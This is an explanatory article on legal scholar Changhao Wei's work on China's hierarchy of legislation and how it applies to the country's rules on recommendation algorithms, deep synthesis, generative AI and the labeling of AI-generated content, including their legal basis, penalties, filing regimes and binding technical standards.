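# Changhao Wei on China's AI regulations and their legal basis

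## Wei's work and the ranks of Chinese legislation

Changhao Wei is a legal scholar who studies China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and runs NPC Observer, an English-language website about it. His work bears on artificial intelligence because China has no national AI statute and regulates the technology mainly through measures that ministries and agencies issue, including four on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labeling of AI-made content. Under Chinese law, a ministry has little power of its own to impose burdens on companies or citizens. It needs a legal basis, meaning higher-ranking legislation that authorizes what it does. Much of Wei's writing explains how the ranks of legislation relate to each other and who enforces the hierarchy.

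Wei (2025), in *About NPC Observer Monthly*, says the site began in October 2016 and its companion newsletter, NPC Observer Monthly, in June 2023. He has a law degree from Harvard, according to *Changhao Wei*, a short profile by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute that has published him. From 2021 he worked at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, mostly on the legislative process and how China enforces its constitution. In May 2026, Wei (2026) told subscribers in *2025 Recording & Review Report* that his Yale fellowship would end in July and that he was still working out his next steps. He planned to keep the main site going, with the longer analyses on hold.

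Little of this work concerns AI directly. Wei discusses the proposed AI Law when it appears in the legislature's plans. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a guide to that year's changes in the rules of lawmaking, mentions AI once, as an example of the "emerging" fields that the legislature must now prioritize. Most of his work is about the legal system in general. It explains how a bill passes, which body may legislate on what, and how a higher body gets a lower one to correct a bad rule. Any conclusions about the AI rules drawn from that general work are inferences and should not be attributed to Wei.

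### From constitution to normative document

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which dates from 2000 and was last amended in 2023, sets the order of rank. No legislation may conflict with the constitution (Article 98). Statutes outrank administrative regulations, which outrank ministry rules (Article 99). Normative documents, such as notices and opinions, rank lowest. They apply generally but do not count as legislation.

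| Rank | Issuer | Formal act |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The full NPC, which alone may amend it | Vote of the NPC |
| Statute | The NPC or its Standing Committee (NPCSC) | Order signed by the President |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Order signed by the Premier |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies under the State Council | Order signed by the head of the department |
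| Normative document | Government bodies at any level | No signed order required |

The full NPC meets for about ten days a year, so the NPCSC, with around 170 members, passes most statutes. A bill normally goes through three reviews at separate sessions. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025), the average time from first review to passage is about ten months, after drafting that can take years. A departmental rule needs only a decision by the ministry's own leadership meeting and a signature (Articles 95 and 96). That speed makes departmental rules attractive for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but a ministry is more limited in what its rule may contain.

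The signature also helps to tell the two lowest ranks apart. Chinese agencies give titles such as "measures" to documents of different rank, so the title settles little. A text that a ministry sends out as a plain notice, without an order signed by its head, lacks the form that Article 96 requires of a departmental rule. (Officials muddy the terms further by using "normative document" in a broad sense that takes in legislation as well. China Daily's *China institutionalizes recording and review system for normative documents* (2026) follows that usage.)

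NPC Observer identifies three kinds of bodies that may issue departmental rules: cabinet-level departments, other agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority, and other bodies named in a statute. The 2023 amendments made the third category explicit. The site's example is the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party body that is a state agency in name only and got its power to make rules from the Cryptography Law. The site considers the change more than technical because it also made such bodies subject to the Legislation Law's limits. When a matter falls to two or more departments, Article 92 requires them either to ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or to issue a rule jointly.

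Local congresses and governments legislate too. A local government's rule has the same authority as a ministry's, each within its own field (Article 102).

Three statutes are the main legal basis for rules about the internet and data. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which the NPCSC amended in 2025, sets security and content duties for network operators. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires those who handle data to protect it according to its importance. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, governs when and how organizations may collect and use information about individuals.

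### What a ministry may not do alone

Ministries may not legislate on some subjects at all, because Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves them for statutes. These include crimes and punishments, restrictions of personal freedom, the basic tax system and the basic civil system. The legislature may authorize the State Council to regulate part of such a matter before a statute is passed, usually for no more than five years, but never crimes or the restriction of personal freedom. The State Council may not delegate this authority to another body (Articles 12, 13 and 15).

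Outside the reserved subjects, the main limit on departmental rules is Article 91, which requires them to carry out a statute or an administrative regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without a basis in one of these, a rule may not reduce the rights of citizens or organizations, add to their duties, or enlarge the ministry's own powers. A State Council decision is a sufficient basis, and it needs no vote in the legislature.

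Stricter rules apply to permits, or administrative licenses. China Justice Observer summarizes Article 2 of the licensing statute as defining an administrative license as permission that an authority grants, on application and after examination, to engage in a particular activity. Articles 14 and 15 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) list the instruments that may create one: statutes, administrative regulations, State Council decisions where necessary and, within limits, local legislation. Departmental rules are not on the list, and Article 17 bars any instrument not listed from creating a license. Under Article 16, a ministry may only specify how to apply a license that higher legislation has created.

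A ministry has slightly more room on penalties. Where a statute or administrative regulation already punishes some conduct, Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lets a departmental rule add detail, but only within the acts, types of penalty and range that the higher text lays down. Where no statute or administrative regulation exists yet, the rule may set its own penalties, limited to a warning, a public notice of criticism or a fine up to a limit that the State Council fixes. A ministry acting alone therefore cannot create penalties such as confiscating profits, revoking a license or closing a business. Normative documents may not create any penalties (Article 16).

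The State Council set the limit on these fines in November 2021, in a notice on carrying out the revised penalty statute (*国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知*, 2021). A fine may not exceed 100,000 yuan, about 14,000 US dollars, or the amount that statutes or administrative regulations impose for similar violations. The ceiling rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that involve financial security or citizens' life, health and safety and have done harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. Under the notice, such fines are a stopgap for urgent needs. If a ministry wants to keep one in the long run and the matter calls for higher legislation, it should ask the State Council to propose a statute or issue an administrative regulation. The notice also forbids drafters to disguise a penalty as another administrative measure to escape these limits.

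For a large technology company, 100,000 yuan is a trivial sum, so a ministry that wants its rule to deter such companies has good reason to tie each duty to a statute that already carries heavier penalties. Doing so also helps give the duty the basis it needs under Article 91, which the power to set a small fine does not provide. Suppose a ministry wanted app stores to verify every user's age. If a statute required app stores to protect minors, the ministry could argue that age checks carry out that requirement, and the argument would depend on how broadly a general clause can be read. If no statute, regulation or State Council decision addressed the subject, the rule would lack a legal basis even if its fine were within the ministry's power.

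### Who reviews which rank

China enforces these limits mainly through a procedure called recording and review. A body that issues legislation has 30 days to file it with a higher body, which checks it and can press for changes. Courts play a small part. They cannot invalidate legislation, as NPC Observer's *Toward a More Rigorous Mechanism for Resolving Legislative Conflicts* (2024) explains. They can review normative documents during a lawsuit against the government, but the same article cites research by the legal scholar He Haibo showing that they avoid doing so.

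Ministries file their rules with the State Council, and the Ministry of Justice reviews them on its behalf. In September 2024, the State Council replaced its 2001 review rules with new ones that took effect that November. Wei described the review system that September in NPC Observer Monthly's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024). By Wei's reading, the Ministry of Justice must now examine every new filing on its own initiative, generally within two months, and state bodies and private parties may also ask it to review a rule they believe violates a statute or an administrative regulation. Reviewers check whether the issuer exceeded its authority, violated higher legislation or skipped a required procedure. The 2024 review rules added three criteria: whether the rule conforms to the Party leadership's major decisions, whether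 its measures fit its purpose, and whether they still fit the actual situation.

If a rule fails review, the Ministry of Justice first seeks a correction through informal contact or a written opinion. It can also refer the rule to the State Council, which may change or annul it. In 2023 the ministry reported 75 problematic pieces of legislation, including 23 rules issued by departments or local governments. All 23 were later corrected. The ministry must now report on this work to the State Council every year, but Wei notes that it does not have to publish the report. A company that thought an AI rule lacked a legal basis would have to complain to the ministry, and outsiders might never learn the result.

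The NPCSC oversees ministry rules only indirectly and cannot annul them. Its own review covers the State Council's administrative regulations, local congresses' legislation and the interpretations that the top court and prosecutors issue. For this review the NPCSC relies on the Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff of more than 200, which begins with an informal approach such as a phone call. If that fails, the Commission sends a written opinion, and only then may the NPCSC annul the text. As of mid-2024 it had never annulled one. NPC Observer attributes this to a political culture that prizes harmony among state organs, and to the NPCSC's dependence on those organs' cooperation in the rest of its work. A December 2023 decision allowed the NPCSC to take the intermediate steps of declaring a text unlawful and setting a deadline for correction, or asking the issuer to amend it.

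Checking legality is only part of the review system's purpose. The NPCSC's 2019 working rules made the system primarily a tool for enforcing the Party Central Committee's orders, according to *Reining in Rogue Legislation*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*. In his May 2026 newsletter, Wei (2026) discussed the Commission's report for 2025. Citizens and organizations sent in 6,705 requests for review that year, breaking the record set in 2021. The report disclosed 11 cases in which legislation failed review. Because the Commission chose these cases, they do not show how often petitions succeed, but they do show what reasons it is willing to state in public.

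One case came from Shanghai, where residence permit holders from elsewhere in China can apply for a permanent local *hukou*, the household registration that governs access to many local services. The city's rules, which it updated in December 2024, required applicants to have no criminal record. Citizens challenged this requirement, and the Commission agreed with them. Wei reads the Commission's explanation as resting on three independent grounds: the requirement conflicted with the constitutional principle of equality, had no basis in national legislation, and went against the Party's policy of sealing the records of minor offenses. Shanghai repealed the requirement in November 2025.

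Although the case does not concern AI, its second ground is relevant because a ministry's rule must meet much the same test under Article 91: if a text takes something away from people, its issuer must be able to point to higher legislation that allows it. It is unclear how much weight the second ground carried, because the Commission gave all three grounds together, and Wei writes only that it "seems" to have treated them as separate.

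In a clearer example from the same report, a provincial high court had issued a document that let judges restart the statutory deadline for deciding a case whenever a new party joined or replaced an existing one. The Commission replied that only the national legislature can regulate litigation systems, and that no national law allowed the deadline to restart. The court had therefore exceeded its authority and infringed litigants' rights. It had already repealed the document, but so irregularly that some lower courts were still applying it, and it had to repeal it again.

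## Three AI rules issued by ministerial order: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

Three sets of rules on AI services took effect in China between March 2022 and August 2023, covering, in order, recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (media that AI has made or altered) and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led on all three. Wei does not appear to have published a detailed commentary on any of them. The closest is NPC Observer's *October 2025* (2025), a newsletter issue that covers amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which is a stated legal basis for all three.

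In NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), Wei writes that a document is an administrative regulation only if it comes with a State Council order signed by the Premier, which rules out anything issued by a State Council agency. The heads of the issuing agencies signed the orders for these three AI rules, so they are departmental rules, whether they are titled "provisions" or "interim measures". China Justice Observer's database entry *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the algorithm provisions as departmental rules. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, calls the generative AI measures the first departmental rules on that technology.

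| | Algorithm provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | March 1, 2022 | January 10, 2023 | August 15, 2023 |
| Order | No. 9 | No. 12 | No. 15 |
| Issuers | CAC and the departments for industry and information technology, public security, and market regulation | CAC and the departments for industry and information technology, and public security | CAC and the departments for development and reform, education, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, and radio and television |
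| Legislation named in Article 1 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, and the State Council's measures on internet information services | The same four | The same three statutes and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress |
| Penalties where higher law is silent | Warning, public criticism, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Warning, public criticism, suspension of the service |

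### What the rules require

The algorithm provisions apply to anyone who provides information to users in mainland China using algorithms that generate, personalize or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work. They therefore cover delivery platforms that assign orders to couriers as well as short-video apps.

Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the tags that describe them (Article 17). They may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8), and they must actively present content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of trending searches (Article 11). Article 21 forbids unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) lists several changes from the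 August 2021 draft. Three more agencies joined the CAC, a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" was removed, and an article on monopolistic conduct was added, probably because the market regulator had joined.

Article 24 created the algorithm registry. It applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", which the provisions don't define. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. It then displays its filing number on its site or app. The same services must also undergo a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations" (Article 27).

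The deep synthesis provisions date from November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their definition already covered question-and-answer dialogue, along with synthetic voices, face swapping and virtual scenes. The English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires providers to verify users' real identities and review both inputs and outputs. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. Such tools also need a security assessment, as do tools that generate scenes or objects that might involve national security or the nation's image. Some of these duties extend to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. The provisions also include labeling duties.

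The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public. Under AGORA's text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information in training (Article 7). They are responsible as content producers for what the service generates (Article 9). If they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report the matter (Article 14).

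The policy was not yet settled, as the word *Interim* in the measures' title suggests. Article 3 calls for equal emphasis on development and security, and *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* finds tension between those aims throughout the measures. The newsletter Pekingnology noted that the agencies had added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the legal basis since the draft for comment, and took this as a sign that they did not want to stifle innovation.

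### The basis for the duties

The test in Article 91 of the Legislation Law applies to each duty separately, so listing statutes in Article 1 does not give every later article a legal basis.

Some requirements in these rules have a clear basis in statute. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that use automated decision-making to push information to individuals to offer them either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. The off switch required by the algorithm provisions closely follows that wording. Article 62 also directs the CAC to coordinate special rules on personal information for new technologies, explicitly including AI, which gives it a very clear mandate in that area.

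The legal basis for the registry is harder to identify. None of the four texts named in the algorithm provisions mentions a register of algorithms, so the CAC would have to argue that filing carries out some more general security duty. Article 2 of the Cybersecurity Law broadly covers the "construction, operation, maintenance, and use of networks" in China, in the translation in CSET's *China Cybersecurity Law* (2025), but an article on a statute's scope is weak support for a specific new obligation. A company could reasonably argue that the registry creates a new duty instead of carrying out an existing one. The requirement to promote mainstream values on front pages raises the same difficulty, because a ban on spreading illegal content does not obviously include a duty to display approved content.

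Perhaps no reviewer has ever had to answer this objection. All three AI rules were already in force in November 2024, when the Ministry of Justice became obliged to examine new filings on its own initiative. According to Wei in NPC Observer Monthly, the ministry could still review them in response to a complaint or as part of a "special review", which covers all existing legislation on one subject. An official gave market entry as an example of a possible subject, which would fit a filing requirement for new AI services rather well.

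### Fines and suspensions

The maximum fine in the algorithm provisions is 100,000 yuan, the most that a ministry may ordinarily set. The State Council fixed that ceiling in a notice dated November 15, 2021. The leadership of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the provisions the next day, according to the text of the *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) on the CAC's website.

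In February 2024 the State Council issued further guidance on fines. If higher legislation punishes an act without imposing a fine, a rule may not add one. The maximum fine should generally be no more than ten times the minimum, with exceptions for areas such as public health and financial security. The algorithm provisions meet both conditions. Their fine applies only where statutes and administrative regulations don't address the violation, and its maximum of 100,000 is ten times its minimum of 10,000. It is less clear how long the fine may last, because such fines are a stopgap under the 2021 notice and this one has been in force for more than four years.

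The same article contains a more questionable sanction. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious, regulators must also order it to suspend "information updates", which would temporarily halt most of a news or video app's business. The penalty statute lets a ministry acting without higher authority create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The 2021 notice warns drafters against passing off penalties as other kinds of measures, which would weaken any CAC argument that a suspension is a corrective step and not a penalty. The CAC also cannot easily rely on a statute for this power, because the clause applies only where statutes and administrative regulations have no relevant provision.

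The deep synthesis provisions avoid the problem. Their Article 22 sets no penalties of its own and refers regulators to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", with heavier punishment for serious consequences. This is the safest drafting of the three, but a provider would apparently face no penalty under this article for ignoring a duty that has no counterpart in higher legislation. The duty to set up a mechanism for dispelling rumors may be one example.

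The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures followed the algorithm provisions. Where higher law set no penalty, regulators could fine a provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan and order it to suspend or terminate its generative AI service. The final Article 21 drops the fine and termination but keeps suspension. This made the measures milder, which was presumably the aim. Legally it was an odd choice, because a departmental rule can clearly create a fine but probably cannot create a suspension penalty.

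The omission matters less when the violation also breaches a statute. Under Article 21, regulators first turn to the Cybersecurity Law, the two data statutes and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and can impose any penalties those laws provide. The suspension clause applies to violations of duties that exist only in the measures.

### Is filing a permit in disguise?

Departmental rules may not create administrative licenses, so the algorithm registry would have a serious legal problem if filing amounted to a license. On paper it does not, because a license comes before the activity and the algorithm provisions require filing only after the service has started. Article 25 also does not authorize the authorities to reject a filing because they object to the algorithm. They must accept the filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete, and give reasons for refusing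 if they are not.

Other provisions make filing more like a permit. Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to keep the service off the market if it violates state rules. If the store asks for a filing number, a company could hardly launch a consumer app first and file ten days later. A provider must also carry out the security assessment early, when it puts new products or functions with public influence online (Article 20).

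Article 17 of the generative AI measures combines the two steps, requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. It does not require approval before launch. Whether the procedure amounts to licensing depends more on how officials apply it than on the word "filing". If they withhold a filing number until a model's answers satisfy them, the procedure has the main features of a license: an application, an examination and a decision on whether the activity may go ahead.

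Article 23 of the generative AI measures requires providers to obtain a permit where statutes or administrative regulations require one for their service. The article creates no new permit, evidently because the drafters knew that ministerial rules could not do so. A future statute or State Council regulation could introduce one without any need to amend the measures.

### Why regulate by departmental rule?

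The obvious reason to use ministerial orders is speed, since statutes usually take far longer. The CAC released its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on August 27, 2021 (Toner, Creemers and Webster 2021, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*) and adopted the final version less than three months later. The generative AI measures also went from draft to signature in about three months.

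Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, argues more broadly that Chinese regulators build expertise and reusable tools by issuing a series of targeted rules. His main example is the algorithm registry, and the texts of the rules support him. The CAC created the registry for recommendation algorithms, and the two later rules use it for synthetic media and chatbots with barely a sentence of new text. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes the same method as a "small-incision" approach that lets the framework evolve with the technology.

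The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the generative AI measures and various local laws offer the public little protection. In her view, they do more to inform and coordinate, which helps the industry. The dropped fine is consistent with her reading. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (2025), describe a system of fragmented laws, technical standards and sectoral frameworks, but their case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI show how pilot projects can help balance innovation against risk.

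Because the rules are fragmented, a chatbot provider can face different penalties for the same omission. All three rules can apply to a chatbot, since it uses a generative algorithm, synthesizes text and serves the public. If the provider never files the algorithm, and no statute or administrative regulation punishes the omission, regulators could fine it up to 100,000 yuan in a serious case under the algorithm provisions. The deep synthesis provisions add no penalty, and the generative AI measures allow a suspension of the service but no fine. Three different groups of agencies issued these rules. If departmental rules conflict, Article 106 of the Legislation Law leaves the decision to the State Council, which is a cumbersome procedure for settling the penalty for a missed filing.

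The more basic objection is that the rules have a thin legal basis, but companies have little incentive to raise it. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts how the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021, two days after DiDi raised 4.4 billion US dollars in New York. The CAC cited unspecified risks and suspended new user registrations. Companies that saw this are unlikely to petition the Ministry of Justice over the legal basis of a registry.

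China could have given its AI rules firmer authority without a statute by issuing an administrative regulation, which may create licenses and set heavier penalties and needs no vote in the legislature. But Wei's account of the procedure shows why the CAC might prefer to issue departmental rules. For an administrative regulation, the agency must get the project onto the State Council's agenda, generally consult the public for at least 30 days, and submit its draft to the Ministry of Justice, which may revise it, shelve it or send it back. The State Council must then approve the result. A revision proposed in June 2025 would limit the annual plan to projects with a finished draft and no major disagreement among those affected. Few AI rules would meet the second condition early on. Even so, the case for departmental rules is strongest in a new technology's first years, and it weakens as regulators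 repeat the same duties in successive "interim" texts.

### AI companions

The CAC has continued to issue AI rules this way. On April 10, 2026, it and four other agencies issued provisional measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI companions and similar products. A blog at the University of Cologne calls them the first national regulation anywhere devoted to such services. The measures apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and they treat users' emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The blog describes people who have had relationships with AI partners for months or years and tell them things they have never told their families.

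The measures appear to take the same form as the earlier three. Agencies issued them jointly, so by Wei's test they cannot be an administrative regulation, and an order signed by the agencies' heads would make them a departmental rule. The limits on fines, suspensions and permits would then apply too. Their legal basis is a harder question, because the three statutes behind the earlier rules deal with networks, data and personal information. Those laws easily cover a duty to protect a companion app's users from data leaks, but a duty to keep adults from growing too attached to the app would need another legal basis.

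## The 2025 labeling measures and the binding force of technical standards

China's fourth set of AI rules, on labeling AI-generated content, took effect on September 1, 2025. It appears to rank below the other three. The CAC and the departments for industry and information technology, public security, and radio and television issued it with a notice instead of a signed order. Its binding force therefore depends on older rules and on a technical standard that accompanied it.

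The duty to label predates the 2025 measures. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, traces its history. Rules from 2019 required prominent labels on non-authentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The algorithm provisions then required platforms that found unlabeled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. The deep synthesis provisions required a hidden label on all synthetic content and a visible one where the public might be confused.

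These rules did not specify what a label should look like. In August 2023, a technical committee proposed specifications in a draft guide, summarized in law firm Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The draft called for text at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen, and the public had three days to comment.

### From the generator to the platform

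If someone asks a Chinese video generator for a realistic clip of a flooded city, Article 4 of AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires the service to label the clip visibly because it could mislead people. The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025; GB 45438-2025), gives the details. The label must say that AI generated or synthesized the content, and it must appear at an edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds. Its text must be at least 5% as high as the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 video. If the user can download the clip, the file must include the label.

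The service also writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the video. This label contains a statement that the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the service, and a unique number for the clip. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The service may provide one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling, and it must keep logs for at least six months (Article 9).

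When the user posts the clip on a video platform, Article 10 requires the user to declare that it is AI-generated. The platform must check the metadata and add a notice that depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but a declaration by the user | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
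| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata. If the clip moves to another platform, only the latest platform's details need to remain, so the file does not list every platform it has passed through. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, gives cost as the reason in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

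OCPL writes that platforms must actively detect unlabeled AI content, whereas Yu says detection is not mandatory. The text of Article 6 supports Yu's reading. It requires platforms to check metadata, but they must flag suspected content only if they have detected traces of AI.

### The rank of the measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as posted on the regulator's website, opens with notice No. 2 of 2025, dated March 7. In the notice, the four agencies tell their local offices to follow the measures. The notice names the agencies, but no official signed it.

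Under Article 30 of the State Council's regulations on rulemaking, a departmental rule needs a signed order that gives a serial number and the date of adoption. The heads of all the issuing departments must sign a joint rule. The copy of the deep synthesis provisions on the State Council's website shows that they met these requirements.

By this test, the labeling measures are a normative document. Yu classes them the same way, describing the labeling system as "one normative document, one mandatory national standard, and multiple practical guidelines". *New Regulation on AI-generated Content* (Chen and Cui, 2025), a short item in Science and Technology Daily, calls the measures a "regulation". Taken literally, that word would put them two ranks higher, but Chen and Cui were probably using it loosely.

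Treating the measures as a departmental rule in substance, because they impose duties on companies nationwide, would create a bigger problem for the CAC. Under Article 2 of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), a rule made in violation of the required procedure is void.

The lower rank also affects who reviews the measures. The filing requirement in Article 109 of the National People's Congress' Legislation Law does not mention normative documents, so the Ministry of Justice's automatic review of new filings probably did not cover the measures. But the lower rank does expose them to review in court, at least in theory.

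### Where the duties and penalties come from

In a statement reposted by zgm.cn (2025), the CAC says that the measures refine labeling requirements in earlier departmental rules. Article 1 names the Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier AI rules as a basis, but only the Cybersecurity Law is a statute. The test in Article 91 of the Legislation Law can hardly be looser for a normative document than for a departmental rule, so each labeling duty must ultimately rest on a statute or on an act of the State Council.

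The main duties on AI services at least have a clear source in the earlier rules. The measures tie the visible label to Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions and the hidden label to Article 16. The platform checks go further than the algorithm provisions, which required platforms to label synthetic content they discovered but not to inspect the metadata of uploads. The CAC could defend the checks as a way to carry out that older duty.

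The users' duty to declare AI content is harder to justify. Article 10 cites no earlier provision for it, and Article 2 describes the measures as applying to service providers. The ban on supplying others with tools for maliciously removing labels raises the same difficulty because it covers "any organization or individual".

The measures set no penalties because a normative document cannot do so. Article 13 leaves violations to existing statutes, administrative regulations and departmental rules. If a video generator omits the label, regulators can turn to the deep synthesis provisions, but those set no penalties of their own. A platform that knowingly distributes unlabeled synthetic content faces more legal risk because the algorithm provisions include a fine. It is hard to identify any official penalty for a user who merely forgets to declare a harmless clip, though the platform may still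 act under its own terms. According to OCPL, the social media platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu) warns that it will limit the reach of undeclared AI content and may suspend repeat offenders.

### Why the standard binds

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state only encourages them to adopt. All industry and local standards are in the recommended category. The code "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, and "GB/T" a recommended one.

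Mandatory standards may cover only certain purposes, including health, safety, national security and the basic needs of economic and social management (Article 10). The State Council must approve them or authorize another body to do so. Companies may not provide a service that fails to meet a mandatory standard (Article 25). Violators face civil liability, a mark on their credit record and penalties under other laws, including the product quality and consumer protection statutes. A recommended standard is not binding by itself, although a company that publicly declares that it follows one can be liable for failing to meet it.

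The rule on text height has a stronger legal basis than the measures it supports, because a statute makes the standard binding whatever the rank of the measures. The penalties are less clear, since a law on product quality does not obviously apply to a free video generator.

The two documents also rely on each other. Article 11 of the measures requires service providers to comply with mandatory national standards. The standard's introduction lists the measures among the "laws and regulations" its drafters relied on, although the measures are a normative document, which is neither a law nor a regulation. The standard came out on February 28, 2025, a week before the date on the measures. The Party's central cyberspace office, which is the CAC under another name, proposed the standard, so one regulator was behind both texts.

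### Wei on Chongqing's rail transit signs

In May 2026, Wei discussed a case about whether legislation can make standards binding by referring to them. In March 2025, the municipal legislature of Chongqing, a large city in southwestern China, revised its rail transit regulations. One provision required operators to install directional and service signs in line with the relevant municipal standards. Citizens asked the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission to review the provision, arguing that the Standardization Law allows local standards only if they are nonbinding.

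The Commission agreed that people could read the provision as making those standards mandatory. It recommended that Chongqing interpret the provision consistently with the Standardization Law but did not ask for an amendment. Wei notes that the regulations set no penalty for violating the signage requirement.

Wei's view differs somewhat from the citizens' argument. He thinks a local legislature may make a particular local standard binding by writing a specific version of it into legislation, because the legislators know what they are adopting and the text cannot change without them. Chongqing instead adopted all local signage standards, "present and future", so city agencies could change the law by changing a standard. In Wei's view, the legislature had in effect delegated lawmaking power to them, contrary to how China divides that power among state institutions.

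Such broad references are common in China. SESEC's *China Updates Guidelines for Standards Referenced in Regulations* reports that Chinese laws and regulations typically cite all the standards in a field without listing them, which can leave enforcement officers unsure which ones apply. A strict version of Wei's objection would therefore apply to many Chinese laws and regulations, not just to the case of one city's station signs.

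Wei does not apply this reasoning to AI labels, but under it, Article 11 of the measures at first looks like Chongqing's provision. Article 11 refers to mandatory national standards in general, without naming GB 45438-2025 or fixing a version. If the standard-setters doubled the minimum text height, companies would have to comply even if nobody amended the measures.

The comparison is weak, though, because Chongqing's standards were advisory until the city's regulations appeared to make them binding. GB 45438-2025 would bind companies even without Article 11. The national legislature also made mandatory standards binding and limited the purposes they may serve, so the four agencies did not delegate any authority by referring to them.

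Wei's objection would apply better to the practical guides that supplement the standard. These are nonbinding, and Yu says more will follow for AI agents and digital humans. If a regulator punished a company just for departing from a guide, it would be treating advice as law, much as Chongqing's provision seemed to do.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC made labeling an enforcement priority on February 21, 2025, two weeks before the date on the measures, according to Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington. Since then, according to OCPL, the CAC's campaigns have mainly targeted companies, while the police have focused on people who use AI to spread fake news. The CAC checks whether AI services have completed their filings, has app stores and platforms remove services that do not label, and acts against tools that strip labels. The police can penalize people for the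 false content whether or not they labeled it.

Yu's figures suggest that large companies complied quickly. In the first four months, services including Doubao and DeepSeek labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms including Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels. These figures come from the regulator and the standards committee behind the system, and they do not measure how much AI content went unlabeled.

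In early June 2026, OCPL's researcher still saw many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat's video channels. This is one person's observation rather than a measured rate, but labeling has well-known technical weaknesses. A screenshot or a change of file format can erase the metadata, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sell tools that remove visible labels. Platforms must then rely on detection software. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% when AI had altered only part of a real image.

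Some companies also charge for unlabeled copies under the exception. Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, puts visible watermarks on free users' output and lets paying users get output without them. Article 9 does not forbid this, provided the company meets the conditions on user agreements and logs.

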